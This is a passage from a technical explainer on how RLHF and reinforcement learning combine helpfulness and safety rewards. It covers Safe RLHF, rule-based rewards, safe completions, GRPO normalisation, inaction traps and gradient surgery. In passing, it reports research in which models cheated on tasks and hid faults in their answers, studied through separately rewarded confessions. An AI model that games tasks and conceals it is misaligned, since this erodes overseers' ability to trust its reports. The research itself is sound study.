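| General | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.42 | Chosen |

The detailed answer wins under the sum, while the general one wins under the product and the limit. The detailed answer also wins if the developer lowers the limit to 0.3, but at 0.8 neither answer is acceptable and the model has to refuse or write something else.

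When the terms are multiplied rather than added, the effect of a small gain in safety, relative to an equal gain in helpfulness, depends on the answer. For the detailed answer, the gain in safety raises the reward 2.5 times as much (1.0 / 0.4), and for the general answer about 0.86 times as much (0.6 / 0.7).

Another advantage of multiplying scores is that their units don't matter. Scoring helpfulness out of 10 instead of 1 would multiply both products by 10 and leave the ranking unchanged. But the scores must have a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to both safety scores would put the detailed answer ahead, by 1.4 to 1.02. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so multiplying them makes little sense.

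### A separate model for harm

Safe RLHF uses a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers then ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. Because of the labels, the cost model learns to give harmful answers a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0, so 0 marks the boundary between them.

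The training objective is

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, the algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, as in the previous section. Dai and colleagues would have liked to limit the cost of every answer, but settled for the average because limiting each one is hard with reinforcement learning. An answer with a cost of −3 can therefore offset one with a cost of 3.

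The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds of collecting data and training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness also improved. The multiplier accounts for only part of this change, because the starting model had no safety training of this kind and the later rounds also added new prompts that had broken the previous model's defences.

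A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to testing the multiplier itself. Dai and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward using seven different weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF in evaluations by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should give much the same incentives at the end of training. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from how its weight changed during training, or from the researchers not testing any fixed weight between 1 and 2.

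Collecting separate labels for helpfulness and safety also helped, regardless of the formula used to combine the rewards. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53% when they judged safety separately.

Later methods keep the two models and change the limit or how it is enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle more than text, divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ so that a large penalty doesn't also make every update larger. At λ = 3, helpfulness has a weight of 1/4 and cost 3/4. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. The paper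 also describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### Fitting weights to written rules

OpenAI has published a method that still adds the scores but calculates the weights from rankings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a safety policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

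R = helpfulness score + w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wn·pn

where p1 to pn are mostly these probabilities, along with a few that describe the answer's overall quality. Depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy, the sum has 18 to 23 such terms.

The policy says which of two answers should rank higher. For each pair, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

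The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose instructions for a crime have a helpfulness score of 2.0 and a polite refusal has 0.2. If the only statement that differs between them is "contains disallowed content", which is true of the instructions, its weight must be −2.8 or lower for the loss to be zero. This is similar to calculating the delivery robot's ethical weight, except that the procedure checks a sample of answers instead of every policy.

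Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the instructions for the grading model. They fitted the weights on machine-written answers, four for each of about 6,700 prompts, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People then judged three models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
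|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model has the best combined score (F1) but not the best safety score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so here it counts a point of safety about the same as a point of unnecessary refusals. A developer who would accept 12 more points of unnecessary refusals for 3 more points of safety would choose the model trained on human data. The judges were researchers on the team, and only 70 of the prompts called for a refusal.

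The method depends heavily on the grading model. The largest one judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's August 2025 paper on "safe completions" uses a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to replace training in which the model decides from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 refused an openly suspicious question about igniting fireworks material at a distance, but answered a neutral version that asked for the same details. The newer method scores the final answer instead:

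reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which helpfulness cannot offset, and one with a borderline violation gets a score between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a clear explanation and safe alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the safety policy's constraints, but multiplying helpfulness by safety does not enforce those constraints. An answer with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5. Giving credit for indirect help makes this outcome less likely. If the refusal offers good alternatives that raise its helpfulness to 0.7, it gets the higher reward.

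The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with the new method and the other trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, which also did better than o3. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

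Neither comparison tests multiplication against addition. The controlled comparison replaced the whole refusal method, including the example answers used before reinforcement learning. Adding the same two scores might have worked about as well, especially with a high weight on safety.

Developers can also keep a reward separate instead of adding it to the total. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI ask the model to follow its answer with a confession that reports where the answer fell short of the model's instructions and policies. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep its reward for the task and also earn a reward for admitting that it cheated.

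Rewarding the confession separately from the answer avoids having to weigh honesty in the confession against success in the answer, but both rewards still train the same network. The confession reward also gives the model no direct reason to make its original answer more honest. Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. It often confessed to faults that its answer had hidden, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

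### What normalisation does to the weights

Whatever formula produces the reward, the training algorithm may change its effect. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. The algorithm adds up the reward terms for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
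4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers, and each earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being safe.

| Answer | Correct | Safe | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage if each reward is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
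| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

GRPO gives the correct but unsafe answers, B and C, the same signal as D, which is safe but wrong. Standardising each reward before adding separates them but ranks D last, because being wrong is rarer than being unsafe in this group and so is penalised more heavily, like the robot's rare collisions after normalisation. The developer still needs to give safety a higher weight to rank D above B and C.

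*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on differences between prompts. On one prompt, two answers might earn both points and two earn none. On another, two answers might earn one point and two earn none. GRPO gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 in both cases, although the better answers achieved more on the first prompt. GDPO standardises each reward separately, which gives 2 and −2 on the first prompt, and 1 and −1 on the second. It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which preserves this difference.

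GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each earn one point, two from one reward and the third from the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. They claim that GDPO avoids this, but when the two rewards have equal weights, their standardised values are exact opposites and still add up to 0 for each answer.

A reward that varies a lot can also influence training much more than one that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. If the algorithm standardises each reward first, both correlations are about 0.71.

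In one experiment, a Llama model was trained to translate English into Chinese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because such outputs scored higher for readability. Standardising each reward separately reduced the figure to 5.6%. Correcting the flawed reward with a large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced it to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% with separate standardisation, which removed most of the difference between the two methods.

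Liu and colleagues found that GDPO improved on GRPO in tool use, mathematics and programming. On competition problems from the AIME, a small model reached 23.1% accuracy with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO, and the share of answers over the length limit was 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. Before training, the model had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On an easier set of problems, a larger model did about equally well with either method. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports that accuracy gradually fell when the rewards were simply summed, but not when they were standardised separately. These experiments reward qualities such as correctness, format and length, so they are only indirect evidence about safety terms.

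A more serious problem with GRPO is that standardising can cancel a safety weight. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct, two are safe, and the safety reward has weight w. The totals are 1 + w, 1 + w, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 whether w is 0.1 or 10. The weight affects the advantages only on prompts where the correctness reward also varies. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case of this with an extra reward for predictions. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and training collapsed every time.

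GDPO applies the weights after standardising, which avoids this cancellation. The weights may still not set priorities as a developer expects. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

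Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition changes the reward itself, much as a breach term did for the delivery robot. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when an answer passes a safety threshold.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four answers have safety scores of 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90, their advantages are again 1, 1, −1 and −1, even if the difference is just grading error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal. Standardising each reward separately doesn't remove this problem.

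Overlapping rewards are another difficulty. If two of three standardised rewards always agree, together they have twice the influence of the third. *CorrGRPO* (2026) takes correlations into account, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so each reward's share stays the same. The paper claims that the methods are compatible, but not that combining them always helps. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that equal weights can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

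### Weights that change during training or at run time

Some recent methods change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts them based on progress on each objective, and reports better trade-offs than fixed weights. *SAW* (2026) is based on the observation that rewards level off at different times. In its tool-use example, the correctness reward soon stops improving while the format reward is still changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the weight of rewards that have little room left to improve. Without this adjustment, it is the same as GDPO.

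These methods sensibly focus training time where the model can still learn. But because the weights follow progress, they no longer reflect how much each objective matters. If nearly all answers are safe, these methods may lower the weight on safety just when the remaining failures are rare and hard to find. A Lagrange multiplier is safer in this respect because it is tied to a stated limit. A developer who uses progress-based weights could get similar protection by setting a minimum weight for safety.

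Other methods let users change the reward weights without retraining the model. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the general setup, in which the model's answer depends on both the prompt and a list of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes the weights in ordinary language at the start of the prompt. During training, it picks these weights adversarially instead of at random and rewards each answer according to them. Blending separately trained copies of the model, as in *Rewarded soups*, also makes the trade-off adjustable.

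*One Model for All* (2026) also puts a list of preferences at the start of the prompt, but trains the model so that its reward scores come close to the listed numbers. The numbers therefore work more like targets than weights. A user who sets safety to 0.5 is asking for a safety score near 0.5, rather than choosing how much safety counts.

Developers can also steer the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives its reward model example judgments, some favouring an answer and some favouring a refusal. As the share favouring an answer rises, the reward model becomes more accurate at identifying when to respond and less accurate at identifying when to refuse. With one of the two base models tested, some mixtures gave high accuracy on both.

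Letting users adjust the weights works well for matters of taste, such as length or humour. It works less well for preventing harm to others, because someone other than the user may get hurt if the user lowers the weight on safety. A company can fix some weights and let users adjust the rest, but it then has to decide which to fix.

### What is known about deployed models

OpenAI has published the reward formula for safety-related prompts and confirmed that it used the method for GPT-5. The evidence on rule-based rewards comes from experimental models, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4 but trained on a much reduced mix of data. The confessions work is also an experiment, and doesn't establish that ordinary versions of GPT-5 had this training. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring answers that both comply with policy and are more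 helpful, a goal that doesn't specify a formula.

An outsider can't tell from the reward formula alone how much a deployed model's training favoured safety. They would also need to know the mix of prompts, the graders and their error rates, and the normalisation. The mix of prompts acts as a weight, although it isn't part of the reward formula. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for an answer, they found a clear trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals. It is also unclear from papers published in 2024 and 2025 which of these methods OpenAI uses in its current models.

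## When do conflicting reward terms trap a learner in a local optimum?

Whatever formula combines the reward terms, an agent can give up before it has learned the task, like the delivery robot that stayed at home because it still drove badly. Suppose a task pays 10 when the agent does it safely and costs 20 when it causes harm, while doing nothing pays 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth

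10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If a successful attempt earns a reward of 10 and a failed one earns -20, the average reward is positive only when the agent succeeds more than two thirds of the time. An untrained agent that succeeds half the time loses 5 per attempt on average, so it learns to stop trying before it reaches that rate. With training it might have reached a success rate of 95%, where an attempt earns 8.5 on average.

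A smaller penalty would keep the agent practising, but the trained agent might then accept too much harm. With a penalty of 5, an attempt is worth 2.5 at a success rate of 50% and still worth 1 at 40%, so the agent would also keep attempting jobs at which it does harm more often than not. An owner who thinks that one harm cancels two successes is right to set the penalty at 20 for the trained agent, but that penalty also prevents the training.

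### Skill against willingness to try

Let q be the probability that the agent attempts the task. Its expected reward is then

J = q · (30p − 20)

When the agent never tries (q = 0), more skill doesn't change its reward, and trying slightly more often lowers the reward as long as its skill, p, is below two thirds. Doing nothing is therefore a local optimum, and the agent would have to both become more skilled and try more often before it gained anything.

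Whether the agent ends up there depends on whether its willingness, q, or its skill, p, changes faster. Suppose both start at 0.5 and the agent follows the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Its willingness changes at the rate 30p − 20, which is negative at first, and its skill improves at the rate 30q·k, where k is how readily skill responds to training. Solving the two equations shows that the agent becomes good enough in time if k is above 1/9 and stops trying if k is below that. Staying at home is usually much easier to learn than driving well, so a low k is probably normal.

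Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) measured this trap in a simulated household robot in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*. The robot must pick up an object and carry it to a target, and it loses 15 points for every metre it moves other objects. All agents in the table trained for 45 million steps.

| Training | Reached the target | Reached it without disturbing anything |
|---|---|---|
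| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| No penalty for 20 million steps, then the penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Lagrange multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Lagrange multiplier starting at 15 | 0% | 0% |

Sixteen of the 20 runs with the penalty from the start, including variants with extra prediction tasks, had success rates below 10%. In those 16 runs, the robot picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes, which earned it a bonus, and then ended the episode within about seven steps, although it was allowed 200.

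The penalty was the same in the second and third rows, so its size alone can't explain the failure. The agents in the third row also trained under the full penalty for 25 million steps without returning to giving up, which suggests that carrying the object was the better policy under that reward. The Lagrangian agents, which used an adjustable weight, did little better, and no better when the multiplier started high.

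### The same trap in language models

GRPO has a version of this problem because it scores each attempt only against other attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty for breaking rules. For example, if the agent broke a rule in two of four failed attempts and did nothing in the other two, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and training makes doing nothing more likely.

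Li and Shi (2026) call this the "inaction trap" in *RLVP*. When they trained agents on a penalty with no outcome reward, success fell to zero on every seed. When they used both the penalty and the outcome reward, the agents still succeeded at simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, and violations fell to near zero. Their full method also rewards compliant actions, starts from a few scripted demonstrations of compliance, and fades out the extra rewards later. Without the rewards for compliant actions and the demonstrations, results were unreliable across seeds.

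On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, adding the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would lower a more capable agent's success rate.

### What theory guarantees

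Policy-gradient methods repeatedly change a policy's parameters in the direction of the gradient of expected return. The main theoretical result, proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), is that these methods reach the best policy in a finite world where the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state. This is surprising because expected return can be such a complicated function of the parameters that one would expect the methods to get stuck. The proof requires exact gradients, small enough steps, and training episodes that can start in any state.

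The proof covers any single reward, and a weighted sum is a single reward. Under these conditions, then, no choice of weights and no amount of conflict between the terms can trap the learner. If it gets stuck, one of the conditions has failed. (The attractors that can arise with advisers are a separate problem, because they come from inconsistent estimates of what the agent will do next.)

The basic method is guaranteed only to reach the best return eventually, and Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that this can take exponentially long as the number of states grows. A variant called natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy, needs at most 2 / ((1 − γ)²·ε) updates to come within ε of the best return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates, however many states there are. It also doesn't need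 the varied starting states. However, exact gradients contain information about states that the agent rarely visits, and a real learner has to visit those states to get it.

### Limited exploration

This is the condition that fails when the delivery robot stays at home. The robot needs its driving skill only in states that occur during trips, and it never reaches those states if it always starts at home and stays there. If some training episodes began in the middle of a trip, the robot would keep learning to drive even while it chose to stay in whenever it started at home. Eventually it would drive well enough to earn more reward by leaving than by staying.

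Agarwal and colleagues show that without enough exploration, the gradient of the return can be almost zero even when the policy is far from optimal. In their example, the agent must move along a chain of states to reach a reward at the far end, and only one of four actions leads forward. If the chain has about 600 states and the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the best policy would earn a return at least 75 higher. Algorithms designed to explore unfamiliar states can solve such chains with a manageable number of samples, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient rather than from the task.

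### Restricted policies

Even with exact gradients and good exploration, an agent can get stuck if its policy cannot act differently in different states. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays on the left, no penalty for staying on the right, and a penalty of 2 for moving between them. The best policy is to go right and stay there.

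Now give the agent a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. If it starts on the left and the discount factor is 0.9, its expected total cost is

10 + 19θ − 27θ²

The cost is 10 at θ = 0 and 2 at θ = 1, but it rises to about 13.3 in between because an agent with a low θ incurs a cost to reach the right-hand state and soon incurs another to go back. An agent that starts with θ below 0.35 therefore learns never to move.

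If the policy had a separate probability for each state, and training sometimes started on the right, the agent could first learn to stay on the right. Moving there from the left would then be worth the penalty. Bhandari and Russo's general condition is that the set of available policies must be closed under policy improvement. This means that if the agent switches, in every state, to the action that looks best assuming it follows its current policy afterwards, the resulting policy must also be in the set. A neural network has many parameters but shares them across states, and it is hard to check whether a given network meets this condition.

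### Noisy estimates

Real learners estimate gradients from samples. In the opening example, an agent with a 70% success rate gains 1 per attempt on average, but has a 22% chance of an overall loss on its first three attempts. If it stops trying after such a loss, it never gets the samples that would correct its estimate.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves something similar for natural policy gradient, the method with the fast guarantee. Many algorithms subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from each reward before updating the policy. If the baseline is lower than every reward, each option becomes more likely whenever the agent tries it, so the agent can settle permanently on a worse option because it happened to try that option early. The paper calls this behaviour committal. It also describes a case where the agent still finds the best option even though the estimates can vary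 without limit, so large variance alone doesn't cause the problem. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a "committal rate" to measure how aggressive an update is, and uses it to explain why practical results depend so much on the random starting point.

A safety penalty can make the reward signal noisier. In some environments of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark for side effects, the penalty looked random to the agent and obscured the task reward. Large penalties also came early in each episode, which discouraged the agent from starting new episodes.

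### What gradient conflict does and doesn't show

Each reward term has its own gradient. Two terms conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, which means that a small step in the best direction for one makes the other worse. For an agent that attempts the task 10% of the time and succeeds half the time, the gradients are:

| | Trying more often (q) | More skill (p) |
|---|---|---|
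| Task reward | 5 | 1 |
| Harm penalty | −10 | 2 |
| Sum | −5 | 3 |

The inner product is 5 × (−10) + 1 × 2 = −48, so the terms conflict. Both terms improve with skill, but the harm penalty for trying more often outweighs the task reward for it. Per unit of step size, a small step along the sum of the gradients lowers the task return by 22 and improves the harm term by 56.

This agent hasn't reached a local optimum, because the total still rises by 34, but it is heading towards one. A designer can't use conflict to determine whether an agent is stuck, because conflict also occurs at good solutions. At the best driving speed, for example, going slightly faster adds exactly as much task reward as it loses through harm, so the two gradients cancel. An agent can also be trapped without conflict, as in the two-state example, which has only one cost.

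### Gradient surgery

Several methods change the gradients before combining them. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other one. When the terms conflict, the task gradient becomes

g_task − (g_task · g_harm / |g_harm|²) · g_harm

and the harm gradient changes in the same way. For the agent in the table, the combined update is then about (−0.38, 5.77) instead of (−5, 3). The agent gains skill almost twice as fast and loses willingness at a thirteenth of the rate.

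MGDA instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here that vector is about (0.09, 1.33), which improves both terms by the same amount. CAGrad stays close to the average gradient but favours the term that would improve least.

In this idealised example, gradient surgery gets the agent out of the trap only while it still makes some attempts. At q = 0, the gradients (5, 0) and (−10, 0) are directly opposed, so neither PCGrad nor MGDA makes any change. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), the paper on CAGrad, notes that the convergence proof for PCGrad covers only two terms with convex losses. Losses in reinforcement learning generally aren't convex. Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every term, and doing nothing is such a point. The owner's weights also matter much less under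 MGDA, because it stops wherever one term can improve only by worsening the other, even if the owner would accept that trade.

The evidence on whether gradient surgery helps is mixed. Yu and colleagues report that it substantially improved learning. The CAGrad paper points out that PCGrad depends heavily on handling the terms in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat more complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of the complex methods may work partly as regularisation. Most of these methods also need a separate gradient for each task, which takes more memory and time.

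Both sides mainly studied networks that learn several tasks at once, which is a somewhat different problem from combining a task reward with a safety penalty. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is closer to the second problem because it applies gradient manipulation to task reward and safety cost. Its tests include simulated robots that earn reward for speed and incur a cost for using energy. Still, given Kurin and colleagues' result, the more complicated method should be shown to work better before it is preferred.

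### Raising the penalty gradually

Splitting the reward among several learners is justified only if it works better than single-agent remedies, the simplest of which is to delay the full penalty until later in training. In the opening example, an attempt is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 10p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. That limit is 10 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at two thirds and 190 at 95%. A designer could start with a penalty below 10 and raise it to 20 once the agent succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

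Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, gradually increased the penalties on joint torque and speed while training ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Low penalties led to unnatural movements, and high ones led the robot to stand still. The researchers multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3, and raised that factor to the power 0.997 after each training iteration. The factor therefore rose toward 1, reaching about 0.77 after 500 iterations and 0.94 after 1,000. The resulting policies worked on the physical robot.

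Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested a more automatic version. Their agents learned from the task reward alone until it stopped improving, and then the weight on smooth, low-effort movement rose to its target. On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, the success rate was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for agents that had the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot, the rates were 65.8% and 52.4%. The exact timing of the switch made little difference as long as the agent had had enough time to learn the task.

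At a target weight of 0.75 on gentle movement, success on the robot-arm tasks was close to zero with either method. The staged agents could learn these tasks without the extra terms, so the problem was probably the reward. At that weight, keeping still may score higher than completing the task, in which case no schedule would help. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2025 study on autonomous trucks, which shares an author with their paper and found staged rewards largely ineffective.

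Another option is to tie the weight to current performance. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) multiplies a secondary reward by the task reward divided by its maximum, so at a task reward of 2 out of 10, the secondary reward has a fifth of its full value. This seems risky for a safety term, because the agent would receive no penalty for harm at any step where it earned no task reward.

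All these schedules let the agent do harm while it learns, which doesn't matter in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a street. *ROSARL* (2023) also warns that large penalties can slow learning, but it addresses this by calculating a penalty that makes the agent minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states. This suits an owner who wants the lowest possible risk, but not one who would accept a 5% risk for the sake of the task.

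### Potential-based shaping

Shaping gives the agent extra feedback along the way. In the potential-based version, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward at every step:

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over an episode, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel out. If the last state has a potential of 0, the discounted additions to the reward sum to −Φ(start), whatever the agent did. Freitag and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that such additions preserve the ranking of policies.

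Suppose the delivery robot is at home, three streets from a customer, the potentials along the way are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and γ is 1. The robot gets 1 extra point for each street it completes, or 3 for the whole trip. If it ends the episode at home instead, it must also get 3 extra points, because the final state must have a potential of 0. If the designer leaves those points out, the extra points favor going out over staying home, which might be helpful but changes the goal.

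The guarantee also limits what shaping can do about the trap. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it leaves exact gradients and local optima unchanged. An attempt at a 50% success rate is still worth 5 less than doing nothing. But shaping can make each attempt more informative by giving the robot feedback, street by street, on which actions helped, so the robot may become skilled before it stops making attempts.

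Ni and colleagues' penalty has a similar form, because the robot regains the lost reward if it puts a displaced object back. However, objects still out of place at the end reduce the total reward, so this penalty changes the goal, as intended. The robots learned to move objects aside and put them back, which they did in about 5% of episodes.

### Keeping the agent trying

The most direct remedy is to keep the probability of an attempt from falling to zero. Agarwal and colleagues add to the objective a term that falls steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. They prove that, with this term, the basic method comes close to the best policy in a reasonable number of updates if training starts in a wide enough range of states. Li and Shi's demonstrations serve a similar purpose by showing the agent compliant behaviour that it might not find on its own.

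In the opening example, a designer could force the agent to attempt the task at least 5% of the time. At first this lowers the average reward by 0.25 per decision, but it keeps the agent practising until attempts increase its reward. In 1,000 decisions, the agent would make 50 attempts and do harm in about 25 of them, so someone has to decide whether learning the task justifies that harm.

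## Does giving each reward term its own adviser remove the traps?

The remedies in the previous section keep one learner with one total reward. Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition gives each reward term its own adviser, and an aggregator chooses actions by the weighted sum of the advisers' Q-values. Whether this helps depends mostly on what the advisers assume the agent will do next.

### Advisers that evaluate the actual policy

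Suppose each adviser estimates the return of its own term under the policy that the agent really follows. A learning rule called Sarsa does this. After each step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards

reward + γ·Q(next state, next action)

where the next action is the one the agent actually takes. All advisers then describe the same future, and each counts a different part of its reward. The weighted values therefore add up to the Q-value that a single learner would estimate from the weighted sum, and the aggregator picks the same actions as that learner. Russell and Zimdars show that an agent whose advisers all use Sarsa reaches the best policy overall.

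This result also limits what such advisers can do about traps. In the previous section's example, a task gave a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 20 for harm, and an untrained agent succeeded half the time. The task adviser would value an attempt at 5 and the harm adviser at −10. The total is −5, the same as for the single learner, so the agent has the same reason to stop trying.

Advisers could still help by learning faster, since some of them need only a small part of the state. If the robot learns to drive sooner, it may drive well enough to avoid the local optimum. That optimum would still exist, but fewer robots would end up in it.

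### How an attractor arises

Q-learning, another standard rule, moves the estimate towards

reward + γ·(highest Q-value in the next state)

This makes sense for a single learner, because it will choose the highest-valued action itself. An adviser doesn't choose the action, so if it uses its own highest value, it assumes that the agent will act to maximise its reward term from the next step on. Laroche and colleagues call this egocentric planning.

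For example, an agent can wait or achieve one of two goals, each worth 1, and achieving either goal ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the egocentric values are:

| Action | Adviser for goal 1 | Adviser for goal 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Achieve goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Both advisers value waiting at 0.9 because each expects its own goal to come next, which can't be true of both. The agent waits and then faces the same choice again, so it waits forever and gets a return of 0.

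For two goals worth r1 and r2, the agent waits whenever γ is above the larger value divided by r1 + r2, so it can wait even when the goals have different values. If the goals were worth 1 and 3, for example, with γ = 0.9, waiting would score 3.6 and the better goal only 3. Laroche and colleagues add that making the agent's choices partly random doesn't help.

In general, a state is an attractor if

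highest weighted sum of the advisers' values for one action < γ · (weighted sum of each adviser's own highest value)

The left side is the highest value the advisers can get from an action they share. The right side is the value they would get if each could take its own best action one step later. Laroche and colleagues prove that this inequality holds exactly when an egocentric agent would choose to stay where it is, if it could. An agent that can't stay still may instead move among similar states without ever reaching a goal.

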